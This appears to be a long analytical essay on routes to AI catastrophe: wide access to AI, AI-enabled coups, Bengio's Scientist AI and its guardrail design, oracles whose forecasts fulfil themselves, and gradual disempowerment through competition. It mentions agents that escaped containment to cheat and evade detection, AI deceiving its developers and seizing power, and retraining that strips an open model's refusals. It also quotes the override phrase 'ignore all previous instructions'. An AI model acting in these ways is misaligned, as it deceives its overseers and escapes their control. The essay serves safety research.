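In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his sceptical reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. The closest thing in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. This shows how quickly a new method can spread, but not that any cartel can now threaten a country's survival, so it doesn't answer Hanson. However, a graph of the damage done by small groups could stay flat until someone discovers a black ball.

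### How wide access turns into risk

Suppose *N* people have access to an AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has the same probability *p* of causing one in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Therefore

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| People with access | *p* = 1 in 10 million | *p* = 1 in a million |
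|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | More than 99.99% |

With a million people and *p* at 1 in a million, there is on average one catastrophe a year, even though almost everyone in this model is harmless.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same equation to estimate how long civilisations last. To get a rough idea of *N*, Sotos counted nearly 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If a new discovery allowed 10,000 such people to end civilisation, and *p* were 1 in 10 million, the total risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

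*N* is much smaller than the number of people with an AI account, because Sotos counts only those who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet Sotos estimates that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with them.

Nobody has measured *p*, and a tenfold error in it can change the result from 9.5 to 63 per cent. It depends on both how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed. Kempkey and colleagues model the expected harm from terrorism as the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. If 1 in 10,000 people with access tries each year and 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, *p* is 1 in 10 million. An AI that made success ten times as likely would raise it to 1 in a million, even if nobody became more violent. Kempkey and colleagues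 judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. They are less sure about severity, because carrying out an attack still involves physical obstacles. These judgements don't include estimates of how large the changes will be.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. One successful attack would give other people the idea, as Bostrom notes, so catastrophes might come in clusters. More importantly, these people all live in the same physical world, so if no recipe for ruin exists, none of them can use one. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2 in a million or zero. The average is still 1 in a million, but the yearly risk for a million people falls from 63 to 43 per cent. Over ten years, a catastrophe is almost certain in the original model but only about 50 per cent likely in this one, because there is an even chance that no recipe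 exists.

Sotos claims that letting *p* vary around an average would make survival less likely. This is true if *p* varies between people, since one person who is certain to act is more dangerous than a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each. But if everyone shares the same unknown *p*, uncertainty about its value makes survival more likely.

The model also keeps *N* and *p* constant. In Sotos's calculations, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable people grows by 1 per cent a year. Better defences could matter even more. With a million capable people and a constant *p* of 1 in 10 million, the risk passes 99 per cent within 50 years, but if defenders halve *p* every year, the risk over the whole of the future is only about 18 per cent. In the model, then, wide access dooms civilisation unless defences keep improving.

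### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Some people would rather rule the world than destroy it. Until now they have needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn others. A group with sufficiently capable AI systems could use them to do much of what these people do.

Suppose a coup fails if even one participant refuses to take part or reveals the plan, and each participant has a 99 per cent chance of staying loyal to the plotters. With 500 participants, the chance that all of them stay loyal is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI systems replaced all but five of them, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Real coups can survive a few refusals, and soldiers often wait to see what others do, so the first figure is too low. But needing fewer people would still remove one of the main protections against a coup.

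AI could also help the new rulers stay in power. Strikes give workers power because employers need their labour, and AI could end that need, much as engines ended the need for horses. Economic inequality wouldn't necessarily make the rulers' hold on power permanent. Many excluded groups had little bargaining power when they gained rights, and Britain ended its slave trade at great expense, largely because of moral pressure. But moral pressure works only on rulers who care about it or who need the cooperation of people who do. A ruler whose police force and economy both ran on AI could ignore it. If nobody could ever remove that ruler or the ruler's successors, almost all of humanity would be permanently disempowered, even though the AI had done exactly what its owner wanted.

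It might not go on doing so, however. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power themselves. A coup by humans could therefore become the takeover that Carlsmith describes.

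### What is new about this danger?

A defender of Carlsmith could say that the human and the AI together form an agent with all the properties his argument requires. This is true, so the argument from misuse shows only that the agency doesn't have to be in the AI, not that agency is irrelevant to catastrophe. Where the agency lies still matters for prevention, because police can arrest a person, investigators can trace conspirators' messages and payments, and one person can direct only so many systems at a time. An AI that acts on its own has none of these weaknesses, but developers can try to fix it by changing its training, which would do nothing to stop an owner who wants to kill people.

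Another common reply is that every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands. Nielsen accepts that his real concern is scientific ingenuity in general. AI mostly adds breadth and speed. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can only explode, one AI model could help with biological attacks, hacking and propaganda, and copying it costs almost nothing. Nielsen also accepts that institutions have largely solved the early problems of thousands of inventions, with exceptions such as asbestos and leaded petrol. He expects them to keep doing so in the short term, but fears that superintelligence would eventually create problems faster than they can solve them. Anyone who thinks the need for experiments and factories will slow AI down has less reason to share that fear.

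### Can anyone restrict access?

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that very capable AI systems with a virtuous character would probably be safe from deliberate misuse, because they quite reliably refuse to serve vicious ends. Such a system would be less obedient than a pure tool, which is an advantage here. But refusals don't help if the user can remove them. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

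In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner thinks governments can't prevent the spread of dangerous models for long. The best model at any given time is expensive to train, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, and a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb takes less uranium each year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

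Toner still wants to delay the spread of dangerous abilities to give society time to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help power companies improve their computer security. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

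Stricter controls would reduce *N*, which would protect people from terrorists but leave them more exposed to whoever still has access. Bostrom thinks that reliable protection against every black ball of the "easy nukes" type would take real-time surveillance of the whole world. A government with that much surveillance and sole access to the best AI would be very well placed to make its rule permanent.

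### Defenders have AI too

Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on defence. They point out that automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The transition was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, can adopt a new technology without waiting for a slow organisation.

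In biology, they argue, an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get. But defenders face physical obstacles too. Sotos notes that once an attack has begun, somebody must detect and identify the germ, develop a remedy, test it, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and get them to people in time. A software patch can spread as easily as a computer worm, but vaccines, unlike viruses, don't copy themselves. So the argument that defenders have AI too is much stronger for computers than for pandemics, unless defenders build most of what they need in advance.

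According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security, and it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons.

### Who would want this, and would it be permanent?

Few people want everyone to die, and those who do are seldom competent. This probably explains much of our safety so far. But under the access model, very few such people could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a capable AI might give them the competence they lack.

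People can also cause a catastrophe without wanting one. Hosu imagines a button that grants your deepest desire but has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone, and suspects that most of us would press it, at least if the risk were hidden well enough. After about 7,000 presses, extinction would be more likely than not. Governments can also have understandable reasons for terrible acts. Bostrom describes a technology that makes it easy to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In a crisis, neither side could then be sure it could retaliate, so both might strike first out of fear.

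Even a successful attack might leave survivors who could rebuild. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found that AI was making potent threats cheaper to create, but that it did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a society's survival. Nielsen uses "existential risk" to cover both extinction and catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions, and suggests that war and failing infrastructure could turn such a catastrophe into extinction. That is possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. The argument that AI could help people cause a catastrophe is therefore much stronger than the argument that it could help terrorists cause extinction.

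Repeated attacks would be harder to survive than a single one. If humanity has a 95 per cent chance of recovering from each catastrophe, its chance of recovering from ten in a row is about 60 per cent, and probably lower if each one leaves it weaker. A lasting dictatorship would not have to be repeated, because its rulers would work to prevent recovery from the start.

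## The case that AI without agency would be much safer

An AI takeover requires a system that pursues a goal. Some researchers therefore want to build AI that is as intelligent as possible but only answers questions. People could still misuse it, but it would have no reason to deceive its developers, resist being switched off or gather resources.

### Tools and services

Karnofsky's 2012 "tool AI" was an early and influential version of this proposal. The program would show the user its best plan, along with the likely side effects and the main alternatives. Karnofsky also thought that people who wanted an agent could first use a tool AI to study how to make one safe.

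In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole economy. He expected advanced AI to arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to plan the trials. Together, such services could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including the research needed to build better services. AI could then speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

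Drexler claimed that people could get the benefits of AI without building agents, not that nobody would build them. Carlsmith's imaginary company is a problem for this view, because its separate programs planned strategically once someone connected them. Drexler's services would avoid this only if people kept choosing the goals and supervising how the services worked together.

### Three ingredients of agency

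The most detailed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
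- Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes in the world over others. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing.

The last of these has a surprisingly broad meaning. Suppose a program has to state the probability *q* that a photograph shows a cat, and a share *p* of similar photographs do. In training it scores log *q* if there is a cat and log(1 − *q*) if there isn't. Its average score is

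*p* × log *q* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* = *p*, so the best answer is the honest one. If the designer counts every cat twice, the first term doubles and the best answer becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A photograph with an even chance of showing a cat now gets 67 per cent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, would say that the second program has a preference and the first does not. The program doesn't want cats, of course, but its answers now depend on something other than the evidence.

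Bengio's group argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would do nothing except state probabilities. The restriction on goals matters more than the restriction on actions, because an AI that only gives advice can still have great influence through people.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

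The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer if the theory is true).

Suppose an engineer asks an AI whether a new cooling system will make a chemical plant explode. One theory of the reaction has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosion. The other has a probability of 10 per cent and implies an 80 per cent chance. Weighting each theory by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8 per cent. If the AI used only the more likely theory, its estimate would be 0.1 per cent, and the engineer might go ahead.

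No computer could add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. With more computing power, the approximation should get closer to the single correct answer. The group expects agents, by contrast, to become better at deception and hacking as they become more capable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version. A Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and an Explainer suggests intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor evaluates these too. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer therefore doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the Predictor, just as a mathematician can check a proof from a stranger.

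### How training is meant to avoid goals

Today's language models first learn by imitating human text, which is full of people who want things and sometimes lie to get them. Later training rewards models for answers that people like. Bengio and his collaborators think both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose, so their approach changes both.

The Predictor would treat a text as evidence instead of imitating it. Before training, a program would label every claim with its source. The claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would be recorded as something Ptolemy wrote, which is true even though the claim is false. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts. The Predictor would have to estimate how likely it is that Ptolemy was right from everything else in the data. If a million websites claimed that the Earth was flat, the Predictor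 would learn about the people who wrote them but would not have to change its view of the Earth's shape.

The second change is "consequence invariance": no part of training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and score it on how well it explains that data. They can't reward it for answers that users liked, or keep the version whose forecasts had the best results after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since that is another question about the world.

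A toy example in the 2026 paper shows what this could prevent. A number moves left or right at random, and the Predictor's forecasts can nudge it. Bengio and colleagues show that if the Predictor treats left and right symmetrically, it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the target, and real goals rarely have an exact mirror image as +5 does.

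### A guardrail for agents

A Scientist AI could also supervise systems that have agency. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software update, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the update would cause serious harm, and ordinary code would block it if the chance was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) places this supervision within a wider system of independent checks, since a good forecast doesn't verify or control anything by itself.

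The same method can screen the Predictor's own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure will produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The system then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so it withholds the prediction.

Many answers that each look harmless could together make a disaster much more likely. Suppose the odds of a disaster start at one in a million and each answer raises them by 1 per cent, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these increases compound over 1,000 answers, the odds rise by a factor of 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, to roughly 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total budget for risk, but they leave the details for later.

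The guardrail also must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. A developer with a superhuman agent would therefore need a superhuman Predictor.

### What exists so far

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and hadn't decided what its final product would be, though its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. An enthusiastic November article by Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

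In the experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models at one sentence and asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use similar signals to recognise that it is in training, which would make its behaviour there less informative. This is a good reason to worry about today's models, but the experiment doesn't test whether AI without agency would be safer.

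Parts of the alternative also haven't been invented yet. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that labels claims must do but don't supply a finished method. They say the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, because those models have already learned to imitate people. But LawZero's short-term plan was to make a guardrail by retraining an existing model. If the first products work this way, they may be useful, but the main safety argument won't fully apply to them.

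### A plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that an AI might work out how someone could reach a goal without itself wanting to reach it. Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger comes from the search that finds the plan. If people carry out a plan they don't understand, it hardly matters that the AI didn't want to carry it out itself.

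Suppose a program searches a million plans for ending all infectious disease. Nearly all of them would do nothing. A thousand would work, but 600 of these would also cause a disaster, for instance by releasing an organism that nobody could control. A plan picked at random from the million would almost certainly be harmless, but if the program picks one because it works, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, even though nobody designed the program to do harm.

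The argument depends on the 60 per cent figure, which is invented. Yudkowsky thinks the share is very high for tasks that would change the world dramatically. For more ordinary tasks, such as designing a vaccine, it is presumably low, and people can test the result on a small scale first. Ngo also thought AI might become better than humans at science before it became good at pursuing large goals in the world.

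Karnofsky would have the user ask the tool about side effects. If the tool's best plan for protecting a cup is to seize the building, the user will read the plan and reject it. Thousands of pages of laboratory instructions are harder to judge. Scientist AI has an advantage over a simple planner here, because the user can ask a separate question about harm and the Predictor has no goal that the plan would serve.

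That advantage shrinks if someone searches for plans that pass the test. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves 1 dangerous plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly flag a single dangerous plan, but a program that tries a million of them will find about 100 that pass. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand such a search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say a rougher definition is enough for their purposes because the Predictor isn't trying to get around it. However, an agent that the Predictor supervises might try to.

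### Predictions change what they predict

Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Even an oracle without plans can affect the world through its forecasts. Suppose everyone trusts an oracle's forecast of how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is 30 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails.

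| Published forecast | Depositors | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay calm | 5% |
| 50% | Withdraw their money | 99% |
| 99% | Withdraw their money | 99% |

A forecast of 50 per cent would be wrong, but either 5 or 99 per cent would be right if the oracle published it. The facts about the bank don't determine which it should publish, even though publishing 99 per cent would ruin the bank.

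An oracle rewarded for accuracy would even score better by ruining the bank. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is also *p*, the average squared error is *p* × (1 − *p*). This is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, for the panic forecast. The panic forecast's error is almost five times smaller because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

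One remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described in 2017. In a random 1% of cases, say, a machine hides the forecast before anyone can read it, and developers score the oracle only on these cases. A hidden forecast can't cause a panic, so the oracle can't raise its score by trying to cause one. It scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

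The drawback is that people read the answer in the other 99 cases. If the bank were in worse shape and had a 40 per cent chance of failing even without a panic, the oracle's answer would be 40 per cent. Depositors would see this and run, raising the real chance to 99 per cent. The oracle would have caused the run despite having no incentive to do so.

Fornasiere and colleagues prefer to ask what would happen if each of several possible answers were given, which would produce something like the table above. They say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. Even if it is solved, somebody still has to choose between 5 and 99 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want to make this choice outside the Predictor, using written rules such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm. This seems right for a bank, but for an election forecast, the people who wrote the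 rules would have a lot of influence over the result.

### Goals could still appear in training

To predict what engineers or generals will do, a neural network has to represent planning. Some researchers fear that training could therefore produce a network that does some planning of its own and has a goal nobody gave it. It might predict well almost all the time, because that keeps people using it, and lie only when a lie would matter.

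Fornasiere and colleagues reply that both ends of the training process are safe. An untrained network is random and has no coherent goals, and the ideal it moves towards is a perfectly honest predictor. What could go wrong is somewhere in between, where every real network would be. For this stage, Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

They sort all the networks that random initialisation could produce into groups whose members predict about equally well. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

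They expect *R* to be tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If a random network had an independent 1 per cent chance of making each error, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

But the errors might have a common cause. If one network in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate this whole type of harm, the chance would be about one in a million, however many errors the disaster needed. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration. That leaves *R* without an estimate. Measuring it directly looks hopeless for the networks that matter, because random networks predict well so rarely that there would be almost none to examine.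 Testing could turn up enough dangerous networks to refute a low value of *R*, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* was low.

The theorem also assumes that *C* has a limit. We might expect a low limit because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so only an accident would favour the dangerous networks. This is a good reason to think that such training is less likely to produce hidden goals than training that rewards results in the world, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible.

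### A short program can turn answers into actions

Someone who wants an agent can build one around a system that has no goals:

1. Write down a goal.
2. Ask the system which action would be most likely to achieve it.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Add the result to the next question and return to step 2.

A surrounding program can turn the system into an agent even if the system forgets everything between questions, because the program keeps the notes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a user could do this, even by accident. If the system is very good at predicting which actions work, the resulting agent could be very good too, and it would have the usual reasons to seek power.

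Fornasiere and colleagues hope to make public access safe partly by letting users ask only about facts, and not about how agents behave. A user could not ask, for example, what an expert chemist would do in their position. But a program can get much the same information through a long list of factual questions, asking whether action A would achieve the goal, then action B, and so on. Safety would then depend mostly on the filter that estimates harm.

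An agent built this way would still be easier to supervise than most, because people can read its written goal and the Predictor has no incentive to hide what the agent is about to do. This helps a careful company, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants a dangerous agent and has removed the filter.

### Would tools lose to agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that safe tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person takes a minute to approve each step and an agent decides in a second, the agent can work 60 times faster. People who wait to approve each step may therefore lose in markets or in war.

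Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because choosing what to learn is a kind of action. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature, in whole degrees from 1 to 1,000, at which a reaction works. A chemist who chooses each temperature can halve the remaining range with each test and finish in about ten tests. Picking temperatures at random would probably take hundreds. Similarly, an AI that decides which data to study and which calculations to run should learn more from the same resources.

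As a partial answer, Bengio's group proposes that a Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and a simple rule could then pick the most informative one. The choice would be goal-directed in a narrow sense, but people could read the rule, and nobody would have to train an agent through trial and error in the world. This approach covers much scientific work but doesn't help a company that wants software to run its business overnight.

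The group largely agrees with Gwern on the economic point. They expect competition between companies and countries to favour agents, and compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both sides risked nuclear war to gain an advantage. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that governments will find it easier to restrict dangerous agents if a safer system offers many of the same benefits. They think technical work can supply that system, but that restricting agents will require laws and treaties.

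Guardrails would make this easier, since companies could keep their agents and add supervision. Businesses may also have a reason to pay for safer systems, since Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. More incidents like these might persuade governments to act. So far, though, Gwern's prediction about what companies would want to build looks more accurate than Drexler's.

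### Which dangers would remain

| Danger | What leaving out agency would do |
|---|---|
| The AI deceives people or resists shutdown for its own ends | Remove it, if training really produces no goals |
| An oracle causes a disaster to make its forecast come true | Remove the reward for doing so, but not the effects of honest forecasts |
| People carry out a plan with hidden harms | Reduce it, if they ask the right questions first |
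| Someone else's agent runs out of control | Reduce it, if the owner accepts a guardrail |
| The AI makes an honest mistake because data are missing | Leave it, though the AI should be less overconfident |
| People gradually hand over their decisions | Leave it, and perhaps make it worse by being so reliable |
| People misuse the AI | Leave it largely to filters, security and the law |

The first row is a large gain because it covers most of the scenarios in which humanity loses control to a hostile AI. But the design could make misuse harder to prevent in one respect. A model trained to have a decent character may itself refuse to help a murderer. LawZero accepts that its training produces no "saint", because the Predictor can forecast whether an action breaks a moral rule without any tendency to follow the rule itself, so any refusal has to come from the guardrail around it.

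LawZero expects this guardrail to resist many of the tricks that work on chatbots. If a user writes "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor treats this only as something a person wrote. But Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse out of their safety argument, and someone who stole the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. The thief would then get its best estimate of a toxin's chance of working, such as 55 per cent, and of which changes to the procedure would raise that chance.

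## The case that no one need intend or steer the catastrophe

In the opening example, the thousands of firms that use AI as a routine tool mean no harm, and the system has no plans of its own. Some researchers think the ordinary decisions of such firms could still lead to permanent human disempowerment, because each firm and government would keep finding good reasons to hand a little more control to AI.

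*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. They also lose much of their other influence, because a strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or AI systems that seek power.

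### Institutions that no longer need people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and most consumers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. An AI system that could do their work would not need years of training, and its owner could copy it at will, so firms would have strong reasons to switch. Students would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the switch harder to avoid.

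Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. The relative kind could happen during a boom. Suppose people direct 99 per cent of an economy and AI systems direct the rest, and the human part grows by 2 per cent a year while the AI part grows by 20 per cent.

| | Output that people direct | Output that AI directs | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 99% |
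| After 30 years | 179 | 237 | 43% |
| After 50 years | 266 | 9,100 | 3% |

After 50 years, people are more than two and a half times as rich, but what they want has almost no effect on what the economy does. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can't afford necessities.

Beliefs that ruin a community have tended to die out with it. That limit might disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, because a harmful belief could then spread without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now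 adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even autocrats have to keep many people content. "Rentier states", which live largely off oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI also did the work of police officers and clerks, there would be fewer people who could refuse an order. Coup plotters might want this, but a finance ministry could bring it about just by trying to save money. The comparison with oil is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

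### Repairing one institution with another

An obvious remedy is to tax the AI systems' output and give the money to people. In the example above, a 50 per cent tax in year 50 would raise the human share from 3 to about 51 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem to the state. The government would provide people's income but would no longer depend on them. Companies that profited from automation would also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. As people lost influence over the economy, they could therefore also lose some of the influence over the state and culture that they would need to repair it.

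Pensioners are an encouraging counterexample. Most do little paid work, yet governments avoid upsetting them because they vote. But their countries still need workers, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day, so it is hard to know how much influence pensioners would keep if nobody worked.

### Firms that automate because their rivals do

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a similar danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the individual steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives, even though different people may lead at different times.

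Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and utilities then start trading mainly with each other, because they close deals faster. Soon they can supply each other with everything they need. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators who judge companies by the benefit to consumers can't show any harm. Board members no longer understand what their companies are doing. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies go on using up farmland, water and eventually oxygen until humans can't survive.

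The ending is the same in a second version, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, where the banks automate as well.

A simple game shows why one cautious firm couldn't prevent this. Two rival firms each decide whether to keep people in charge, and the table gives the first firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
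|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people in charge | 10 | 4 |
| Firm automates | 14 | 7 |

Each firm earns more by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and each earns 7 million instead of the 10 million it would earn if neither did. If one firm appointed a more cautious chief executive who kept people in charge, its profit would fall from 7 million to 4 million and its rival would still automate. A fine of 5 million for automating would lead both firms to keep people in charge, because automating would then earn a firm 9 million instead of 10 million if its rival kept people in charge, and 2 million instead of 4 million if its rival automated.

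### Must competition be an optimiser?

Competition can be seen as an optimisation process with profit as its proxy. Critch prefers to call competitive pressure a "control loop" that keeps pushing production in the same direction, and does not treat it as an agent.

The argument requires only that firms that keep people in charge lose ground on average. Calling competition an optimiser adds the prediction that if one route is blocked, companies will find another. In Critch's third version, for example, some governments demand detailed reports and companies move to countries that don't.

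Competition in real markets is often less severe. One commenter on Critch's essay points out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have a similar effect. Another commenter thinks that most of the danger comes from agents and that the essay distracts from it.

The second commenter has a point about this story. Critch says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their early training, so the story already contains misaligned AI. If the software did what its owners wanted, they could tell it to leave enough oxygen for people to breathe. Each owner might still prefer that other companies made the sacrifice, but this is an ordinary pollution problem, and governments have solved many of those. The story is much more convincing as an account of how competition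 could spread misaligned AI than of why aligned AI would kill everyone.

### Structural risk and fast decisions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so look only at the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, in which one also considers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

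Their example is the Uber self-driving car that hit and killed a woman in 2018. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. Better vision software wouldn't have prevented the death, even though it looks like an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the categories overlap, and that a separate class of "structural" risks would have vague boundaries. It is probably best to treat structure as one of several causes.

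Military competition is harder to regulate than competition between companies, because no authority stands above the countries involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every country takes this position, a false rumour that one of them has adopted such weapons could start an arms race.

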